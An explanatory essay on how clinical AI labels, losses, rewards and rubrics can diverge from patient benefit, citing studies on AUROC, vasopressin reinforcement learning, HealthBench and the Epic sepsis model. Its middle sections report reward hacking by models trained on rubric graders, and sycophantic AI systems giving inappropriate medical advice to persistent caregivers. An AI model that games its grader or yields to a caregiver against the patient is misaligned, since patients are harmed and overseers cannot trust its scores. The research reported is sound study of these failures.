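Treatment can also distort labels that record patients' later outcomes, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that this happens because decision makers usually want to know what would happen in a situation that may never occur, but the records contain only what did happen. Tal also argues that this mismatch would persist even with complete data and no underlying health inequalities, and that it makes models look more accurate than they are.

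Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital that withdrew radiotherapy from the patients who benefit most from it. Some invented numbers for this hospital illustrate what happens to the usual measure of performance.

Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group are alive after six months. Without it, the figures are 65% and 30%. The hospital has always treated everyone, so a model trained on its records correctly predicts survival rates of 70% and 50%. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

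| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow group alive | Fast group alive | Total alive | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the old policy) | 350 | 250 | 600 | 0.60 |
| Only the slow group (the model's policy) | 350 | 150 | 500 | 0.70 |
| Only the fast group | 325 | 250 | 575 | 0.58 |

The AUROC comes from pairing each survivor with each patient who died. Under the old policy there are 600 × 400 = 240,000 such pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 87,500 of them and the same score in 115,000, which count half, so the AUROC is 145,000 / 240,000 = 0.60. Under the model's policy 100 more people die, all from the group with low scores, so the scores better separate survivors from patients who died, and the AUROC rises. Treating only the fast group would spare just as many people the side effects, with 25 more deaths than under the old policy, and the model's AUROC would fall.

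Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the general result for a simple case, in which doctors used to treat everybody or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups. If a treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC cannot fall. If doctors used to treat nobody and now give a helpful treatment to high-risk patients, the AUROC falls because the treatment works. Even in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

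Checking calibration after deployment does not establish whether such a model helps or harms patients either. In the example, the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survived, so a check would find an error. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which stays calibrated after doctors start to act on it has changed no outcomes, because doctors either treat the same patients as before or changed treatment only where it makes no difference. A model that improves outcomes must therefore lose some calibration too.

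A fixed rule can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If this rule excludes stem-cell transplant recipients, the hospital will have no new cases to show that better machines have improved these patients' chances.

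### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

One remedy is to include the treatment in the definition of the outcome. Y is a patient's observed outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have without treatment. A doctor deciding whether to start treatment needs E[Y(0)|X], the average outcome without treatment among patients with the same inputs X. An ordinary model estimates E[Y|X], the average outcome under the treatment decisions past doctors made.

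Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out how to get the first from ordinary records:

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, T=0] = E[Y|X, T=0]

The right-hand side can be estimated from untreated patients alone. The first equality requires that, among patients with the same X, past treatment decisions were unrelated to how patients would have fared untreated (ignorability). The second requires that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is Y(0) (consistency). One patient's treatment must also not affect another's outcome, as it might if they compete for the same intensive-care bed. Every kind of patient for whom the model will make predictions must have had some chance of going untreated (overlap).

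An equivalent method, which relies on the same assumptions, weights each untreated patient by one divided by the probability that such a patient went untreated. If doctors left one in four patients of a certain kind untreated, each untreated patient counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar patients who were treated.

The radiotherapy hospital's records lack overlap because the hospital treated every patient. No analysis of those records could show what happens to a patient with a fast-growing tumour who gets no radiotherapy.

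Failures of ignorability are harder to notice. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand to predict cardiovascular disease within five years. For one example patient, a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure tablets, the model predicts a risk of 11%. Changing her entry to say that she takes no tablets lowers the predicted risk to 8%. She should not stop taking them, because people on the tablets had probably had high blood pressure in the past, which raises the risk by itself and which the model did not include. Training the model only on people who take no tablets would give about the same misleading 8%.

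Van Geloven and colleagues also report that many developers select patients in a way that leaves their models unable to inform the decision to start a treatment. In a review of 58 studies that predicted death among people on ECMO, every study included only patients who received it, although the stated main aim of eleven was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Ignoring treatment that begins during follow-up is no safer. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for people in its data who started statins during follow-up, so a person may have a low score partly because similar people later took the drug.

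Randomised trials avoid most of this, because chance decides who gets the treatment. But trials tend to be small and to exclude many of the patients doctors see. Ordinary records cover more people, but they can fill this gap only if they include the reasons for treatment and the dates when it started and stopped. Clinicians have to supply the list of reasons, because no one can tell from the data alone which reasons are missing.

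When a treatment is scarce, even a correct estimate of Y(0), the outcome without treatment, may not be enough to decide who should get it. In the invented example, survival without radiotherapy is 65% for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones, but the decision should depend on how much radiotherapy improves survival, which is 5 percentage points for slow tumours and 20 for fast ones. The patients at highest risk also benefit most in this example, but in other diseases they may be too ill to benefit. A hospital that wants to allocate treatment by benefit therefore has to estimate the outcome both with and without it.

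Analysts now often ask language models to write this kind of code, but without guidance in the prompt, the code for healthcare tasks seldom corrects for past treatment. Zhang and Coston gave eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic prediction tasks in which past decisions had affected the recorded outcome. Without guidance, none of the healthcare code from the six models tested in August 2026 dealt with this, and only 2% of that from five newer models did. In 40% of the newer models' healthcare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99–100% of the code across all settings was right. For the newer models, describing the intervention and the purpose of the prediction was nearly always enough.

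That fix is easy for anyone who has already named the decision, but someone who hasn't may accept the model's choice. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### When nobody can know the outcome

Sometimes the assumptions fail for the patients whose outcomes doctors most want to predict. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they stop, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors stopped life support in the past.

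*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients at one American hospital. Only 1,068 had an outcome that could serve as a label: 726 woke up and left hospital alive, and 342 did not recover. Among the other 1,429 patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could see whether their brains would recover.

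In an earlier study, three to five experts reviewed a summary of each uncertain case. They estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven ranges between "no chance" and "more likely than not". Most answers fell in the two lowest ranges, at 1% or less. Shen and colleagues turned the ranges into numbers, averaged them for each patient, and trained models that gave these averages different amounts of influence.

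The table shows four of the models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The last column gives the average distance between the model's probability and the experts'.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
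| Decision trees, experts' averages added as labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, moderate expert influence | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong expert influence | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The four models perform about equally well by AUROC. On the uncertain cases, the first model's predictions differ from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the last model's by about 5. The last model came closer partly by giving low probabilities of recovery to almost everyone, including patients who recovered. This hardly affects the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it makes the probabilities inaccurate. Since 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, predicting a 68% chance for each of them would give a Brier score of about 0.22. Both expert-influenced neural networks scored worse than that. Of the models in the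 table that used the experts' estimates, only the decision trees scored better.

Some of this trade-off may come from the data. The models had only nine pieces of information about each patient, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, and no brain-wave recordings. If two patients have the same recorded data, a model gives them the same probability. That probability can't suit both if doctors continued treatment for one because of something they saw at the bedside. Better inputs might allow a model to do well on both measures.

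The experts' estimates are also a proxy. Shen and colleagues accept this and do not call them true outcomes. The experts trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support from patients who look hopeless, so they have seldom seen such patients given more time. They may therefore all be too pessimistic, in which case agreement among three of them would be weak evidence that their estimates are right. The researchers also had to choose how to turn the experts' answers into numbers, and the main analysis used the top of each range, up to 50%.

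The alternatives are worse in some respects. Recording every uncertain patient as a failure treats their chance of success as zero, which is lower than the experts estimated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which leaves less data to learn from. Here, that would mean discounting most of the cohort and relying on patients for whom doctors had more hope. A model trained that way would probably overstate the other patients' chances, though nobody can say by how much.

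The experts' estimates help reveal that models with the same AUROC differ on more than half the patients, but they are a poor basis for deciding to end treatment. A model that matches them gives a doctor a rough idea of what a panel of colleagues would say. That has some value in a hospital without specialists, but the model cannot correct a mistake that the colleagues share.

Two kinds of evidence would help. The same experts could rate patients whose outcomes are known, without being told the outcomes, which would show how accurate their estimates are for at least some people. Hospitals where doctors withdraw life support later, or seldom, could report what happened to patients for whom other doctors would have withdrawn it sooner. Families often help decide how long to wait, and they may disagree with the definition of success. Shen and colleagues counted a category of serious disability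 as a favourable result because such patients often continue to improve after discharge, while many other studies count it as a poor one.

### Recording the gap

Even after a team has taken these steps, the label will usually be imperfect, and the model's users need to know how. Kernahan and colleagues found that the three papers with mismatched labels explained the problem in the body but not in the abstract. The back-pain abstract described the model as "suggesting optimal treatments", when it predicted where clinicians had referred people. The depression abstract described a tool that identified patients at risk of depression, though it had learned to find those who would get a diagnosis. A hospital manager who read only the abstracts would have misunderstood what both tools do.

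The record should therefore appear with every prediction and name both the label and the decision. For the back-pain tool, it might read: "Predicts the referral that past clinicians would have made. Nobody has checked whether those referrals helped." A tool with that record could be acceptable for planning how many physiotherapy appointments a clinic will need next month, but nobody should use it to choose a patient's treatment.

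Kernahan and colleagues also want teams to set conditions for success and failure before they start, including when they will stop. For the depression project, one condition might have been that at least one label must catch a reasonable share of the cases that cancer doctors miss. None of the labels the team tried was good enough, so under that rule the team would have had to screen a sample of patients for depression before building the model.

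## Writing losses, rewards and grading rubrics

After choosing a label, a team has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually leads to a second look and perhaps some unnecessary antibiotics. Developers also have to score each treatment outcome for a system that recommends treatments, and each answer for a language model in training. They can get these numbers wrong even when the medical knowledge behind them is sound.

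### Weighting errors during training

The usual way to build the cost of errors into a prediction model is to multiply the loss on the serious ones. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the ordinary logarithmic loss is −log p, and the weighted version is

loss = −w log p

If doctors judge a missed pneumonia to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers set the loss weight w to 99 for X-rays labelled as pneumonia and to 1 for the rest. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this produced a worse model by the doctors' own standard.

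Weighting changes the output that training aims for. If an X-ray has a true probability q of showing pneumonia, the output with the smallest weighted loss is

99q / (99q + (1 − q))

The ideal output is 96% for an X-ray with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. These outputs are almost the same, so the model gains little by learning to tell the X-rays apart. Autor and colleagues explain that a single loss function governs two tasks, learning what an X-ray shows and choosing what to report. The weights are right for choosing what to report, but they weaken the incentive to learn over most of the range of probabilities.

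Their alternative is to train the model with the ordinary loss, so that its outputs approximate the true probabilities, and apply the formula afterwards. For a yes-or-no decision, this means flagging every X-ray with a probability above 1%, the point at which the expected costs of the two errors are equal.

The researchers trained a neural network on chest X-rays five times with weighted training and five times with the weights applied afterwards. The weighted loss averaged 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the weights applied afterwards, a reduction of 7%. Applying the weights afterwards did better in every run and at every stage of training. It also improved the final decisions about pneumonia by about 6% on a score that used the 99-to-1 weights. The gains were smaller for other conditions. For an enlarged heart, the loss fell by 4.5%, but the decisions were no better. Leaving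 out the weights altogether was worse than weighted training, so the adjustment afterwards is essential.

The result is better supported than the explanation for it. Autor and colleagues point out that the weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training data, so many of the X-rays probably had probabilities near zero. Whether or not the explanation is right, a hospital that judges the errors differently can move the threshold without retraining the model.

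Someone has to choose how much weight each outcome gets. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that decision analysts have long used to measure how much people value different states of health. In a "standard gamble", a patient chooses between living with a condition for certain and a gamble that offers normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the patient has no preference, and that p becomes the value of life with the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers are sensitive to wording, but they are better than an engineer's guess. A group's average may not suit a particular member, but a threshold set after training can differ from one patient to the next.

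### A treatment recommender's reward

Treating a patient takes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks an action based on the patient's current condition. Each step yields a reward, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward t steps from now is multiplied by 0.99^t.

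In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied this method to patients with dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection. Doctors first give these patients norepinephrine to raise their blood pressure, and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. The study used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to work out when to add it. Lesnick summarised the main results for the website JournalFeed. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin earlier and while norepinephrine doses were lower. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

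The reward included −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose, according to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example. The penalty for death looks much larger, but the small rewards can accumulate. Suppose that a patient's dose falls at each of twenty steps and that the patient then dies at step 20:

Twenty reductions: 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^19 = (1 − 0.99^20) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 18.2

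Death at step 20: 20 × 0.99^20 ≈ 16.4

On these two terms alone, the patient who died finishes almost 2 points ahead. A patient who survived after a single reduction would have at most 1 point. These two numbers don't rule out that the OVISS model sacrificed lives for lower doses, but the example doesn't show that it did, because few patients would have twenty reductions in a row and the example leaves out any other terms in the reward.

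The surrogate is also a concern because vasopressin itself raises blood pressure, so adding it often allows doctors to cut the norepinephrine whether or not the patient will live. Murray and colleagues cite trials in which vasopressin and related drugs reduced the need for drugs like norepinephrine, but the evidence that they prevent deaths was weak (relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). A reward for lower norepinephrine doses therefore favours vasopressin for this effect, much as a reward for fewer irregular heartbeats would have favoured the drugs in the CAST trial. A model trained this way might recommend vasopressin for most patients even if the drug saved none of them.

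The OVISS team tried discount factors from 0.90 to 0.99 and equal weights for every reward component, but neither change settles the problem. Murray and colleagues object that equal weights make death matter even less. A lower discount factor can also have this effect. At 0.90, the twenty reductions in the example add up to 8.8 points, while the death at step 20 subtracts only 2.4.

Murray and colleagues suggest a "mortality-dominant" test, in which the surrogate rewards can never outweigh the penalty for death. If the policy's advice changes a great deal under this new reward, the old advice depended heavily on the surrogate rewards. The penalty would have to exceed about 22 in the twenty-step example and 106 over 72 steps, so a designer cannot choose a safe penalty without knowing how many steps a patient's treatment may last. Capping the total reward for dose reductions would also work.

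They also recommend comparing the model with better simple rules. One rule that the OVISS team used for comparison started vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Guidelines suggest considering vasopressin from about 0.25, so a rule with that threshold would be a fairer comparison. If that rule did as well as the model, the model would have learned little beyond starting the drug sooner.

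The odds ratio of 0.81 is for death, which is the intended outcome. But it comes from comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with the model to those whose doctors didn't, and the data did not capture important differences between the two groups, such as whether they got the right antibiotics. An unrecorded factor associated with a 46% difference in the likelihood of both vasopressin treatment and death could explain the whole benefit. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* describes both major randomised trials of added vasopressin as inconclusive. To find out whether the model's timing saves lives, researchers would have to randomise patients to that timing or usual care.

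### Grading answers against a rubric

No simple formula measures the quality of written advice, so developers write a rubric and have another language model apply it. A prominent medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria that physicians wrote for each one. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something an answer should avoid. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points. HealthBench also has "consensus" criteria, which check broader matters such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

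Rubrics of this kind work reasonably well for testing a model but less well as a reward, because training reinforces whatever earns points. This can lead to reward hacking, a form of Goodhart's law in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the intended task.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics. A single language model graded the answers during training. Three stronger models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same answers, and the researchers counted how often all three judged a criterion unmet when the trained model had just begun to earn credit for it.

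With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Common grading mistakes included giving credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that covered the right topic without making the required claim. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other model was still improving when training ended.

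A stronger grader solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model trained with the stronger grader to the untrained original. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

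The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the points were for including something, and less than 9% were for getting facts right or leaving things out, compared with 76% and 22% in HealthBench. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about the grader's role, because the researchers planted the flaws themselves. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench, and in some runs added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a particular quirk. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and ordinary training raised this to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score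 fell to 36.1. With a bonus for words of blessing, it was 43.2, so most of the benefit of training was lost. The model never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular format, so a flaw in the grader does not always do damage.

### Repairing the rubric

The two main proposed fixes assume different causes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and one is to send a newborn with a fever to hospital at once. An answer that omits this but meets the other nine still scores 90%.

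The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of score that training is meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which they kept out of training. When they trained Qwen3-4B with the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

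The developers were able to predict the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Other developers could copy this test, which is much cheaper than a training run.

The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and choosing tests. An answer earns a stage's points only if it meets every criterion in that stage and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other rewards.

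| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped into stages | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and shorter answers recovered almost none, so the way the points combine matters a good deal. But ProRubric did no better here than asking the grader for one overall score, and it still left the model's answers 17 points less appropriate than before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the specific criteria. That is generous, because the parent of a sick baby needs the right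 decision more than a complete list.

A simpler method, training the model to imitate sample answers with no reward, did better on this task. It raised the model's appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's HealthBench score, but the model lost almost 6 points on a medical exam. A developer should at least try imitation before building an elaborate reward.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, start from the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. An ordinary rubric measures recall (R), the share of the desired content that an answer includes. It says little about precision (P), which they define as the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Their reward, called FORK, combines the two. In its simplest form it is the harmonic mean:

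reward = 2PR / (P + R)

Padding lowers an answer's score sharply because the score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average. To decide which sentences are necessary, the method gives each criterion one unit of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter of the credit.

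The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and had GPT-5.4 compare the answers with those of the untrained model. The trained model won 3.1% of the comparisons with the standard rubric reward and 68.0% with FORK. On HealthBench questions, the win rates were 7.1% and 74.1%. Recall was slightly lower with FORK than with the standard reward (32.5% against 35.7%), and the answers were 62% shorter. Adding two general criteria to the rubric, for necessity and correctness, gave a win rate of 4.3%. In a weighted sum, a model can easily offset the points it loses on two criteria by gaining points on others.

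FORK looks like the more promising fix because its trained model beat the untrained one in blind comparisons. ProRubric's trained model did not clearly do so, although the two papers used different models and judges. Both papers tested only small models, and AI judges did the scoring. The grader that supplied FORK's reward also agreed only moderately with stronger models about which sentences were necessary (a correlation of 0.53), so with longer training the model might learn to exploit that judgement too. None of these experiments measured how the answers affected patients or doctors' decisions.

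### Giving users the advice they want

A rubric is an attempt to describe good advice, but developers also train language models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This training can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it goes along with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is particularly dangerous in medicine when the user is asking on behalf of someone else.

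In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works, divided equally among older adults, children and animals. They told each AI system to act as a doctor or vet, while a second model played the caregiver, who was the patient's adult child, parent or owner. The medical facts stayed the same, but in some conversations the caregiver just asked what to do, while in others the caregiver kept asking for a treatment that was worse for the patient.

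The table shows how often the system gave inappropriate advice within five turns, counting only cases in which its first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

| AI system | Neutral caregiver | Caregiver wants worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
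| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the systems resisted the first request but complied later. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases on the first turn and 42.0% by the second. In one conversation, it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was spitting up milk, while still listing its clinical objections. Testing only the first turn would miss most of these failures.

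The true effect may be smaller than the table shows, because an AI judge decided which answers were inappropriate. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In a matched subset, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 20.0 percentage points according to one trainee and 16.7 according to the other, compared with 46.7 according to the AI judge. The simulated caregivers were also unusually persistent, so the figures don't measure how often such failures happen in practice.

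The systems hardly distinguished between a patient's wishes and someone else's. In 112 cases about older adults, the researchers had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the worse option. Failures rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and by 33.4 when the child did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An older patient may refuse a treatment for reasons of their own, but an adult child's preference does not carry the same authority. By the time the systems first gave in to a caregiver and gave bad advice, they had asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested checking them, only 12.6% of the time.

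Mishra and colleagues told the systems to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. In the children's cases, this cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including, but these systems still failed far too often to rely on it.

The study did not trace the failures to any particular reward. Training on users' approval could well produce them, since only the parent, not the baby, can rate an answer on the spot. Doctors who use decision support also ask on someone else's behalf, and they sometimes start with a mistaken preference. A system that gives in to a persistent parent may also give in to a persistent consultant.

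### Writing clinical values down

A reward always favours somebody's wishes, and changing a language model's role can easily change whose wishes it favours. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, used the case of a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear disease. GPT-4 recommended treatment when it took the role of a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay when it took the role of a health insurer's representative.

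In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue that developers should state such choices openly. They write mainly about mental health, where a product built to keep people talking may slowly make them worse, but they apply the argument to healthcare generally. Some AI companies already train their models with a constitution, a written set of principles. A language model compares pairs of answers using those principles, and a second model learns to imitate its judgements and supplies the reward.

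Williams and colleagues consider existing constitutions too general for clinical work. A principle about the user's wellbeing doesn't settle whether to comfort an anxious person who repeatedly asks for reassurance. A therapist might decline, because reassurance can strengthen the person's habit of avoiding what they fear. A clinical constitution would cover such cases, drawing on the professions' existing ethical codes. Writing values down also lets psychiatrists and others object to specific ones, which they can't do when a preference exists only in a reward model's parameters.

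They want the health professions to help write this constitution, along with people who have lived with the conditions it covers. It should allow for different schools of therapy and different cultures. At present, developers are often less deliberate about whose views they include. Yu and colleagues note that the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, got feedback from only about 40 contractors. Wider consultation will not remove every conflict, because patients, doctors and insurers want incompatible things. A constitution for decision support would have to explicitly put the patient's interests ahead of the insurer's, since an average of the two would serve neither.

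Examples of good decisions are an unreliable substitute for principles. Harvard Magazine reports that Kohane compared his choices between pairs of simulated patients with those of three language models. When he gave the models sample decisions as guidance, GPT-4 agreed with him more often, but Claude agreed with him less often. Those models are now old and Kohane was the only judge, so the result is mainly a reason to test how examples affect a newer model before relying on them.

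Williams and colleagues also propose a standard for regulators called alignment plausibility. A developer would have to show that a product's stated values, its training and its oversight after release are all consistent with safe and beneficial results. The claim would apply to a particular product and use, since many products can be built on the same language model. Developers would choose their own measures, and regulators could set minimum requirements. The standard is modeled on biological plausibility, a manufacturer's argument that a device or drug works through a known mechanism.

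They raise the most serious objection themselves, which is that even an ideal constitution affects the product only through AI judges and a reward model, each of them another proxy. If the judges learned from the same kind of user approval that the constitution is supposed to correct, then "alignment is effectively supervising itself". The rubric experiments support this worry, because models learned to satisfy the grader while giving worse answers, even though rubrics are more specific than a constitution. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping some clinical principles out of training, as the ProRubric researchers did with the consensus criteria, and by having clinicians grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

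The comparison with biology also raises a problem, because the drugs in the CAST trial were biologically plausible and still killed people. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence, before and after release, that a system follows its stated values. But following them is still a proxy for helping patients, since a system could do so faithfully without making anyone healthier. A regulator that adopted the standard would therefore still need to ask for data on patients' outcomes.

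## Restricting the data and sources a system may use

Even with a good label and a sensible reward, a system can go wrong because of the information it uses. Developers can restrict a prediction model's inputs, since an input can reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict; the documents a language model may consult, since a document can be out of date; and the companies that may supply content, since a supplier can have products to sell.

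### A sepsis model that relied on doctors' suspicions

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before their staff notice anything. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used data from the electronic record, including antibiotics, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for each hospital patient every 20 minutes.

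Doctors give antibiotics for sepsis because they already suspect it. A model that uses antibiotic treatment to predict sepsis therefore has label leakage, meaning that it relies on information that already reveals the answer. If its score jumps after a doctor orders treatment, the score may well be right, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

The label used for Epic's sepsis model had a similar flaw. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Clinicians miss some cases, and Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model in 2021, objected that this method trained the model to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them.

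In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the model's accuracy depended on timing. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier. A score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

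| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The usual test of such a model, shown in the middle row, therefore includes many scores from after clinicians had started to act. Once those scores were excluded, the model did no better than guessing. Blood culture orders made the most difference, with an AUROC of 0.53 when only scores from before the order were counted, compared with 0.61 for scores from before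 an order for fluids.

Leakage is only part of the explanation, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 before the criteria were met and 0.51 before treatment.

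The simple model lost 0.09 and Epic's lost 0.15. If the simple model's loss came only from having earlier data, the same cause may explain roughly 60% of Epic's loss, although the models differed in other ways. Leaving out the orders barely lowered the score on the usual test (0.60 against 0.62), but it did not produce a useful early warning either. Removing a leak makes a model's measured accuracy more reliable but adds no information about which patients are getting sick.

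### Epic's reply and the field studies

Epic replied that hospitals had seen benefits in practice. A spokesperson cited 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and patients receiving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

The mortality figure is weak evidence. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that it comes from a study that compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert and used billing codes to identify sepsis. Staff who look harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if the alert saves no lives.

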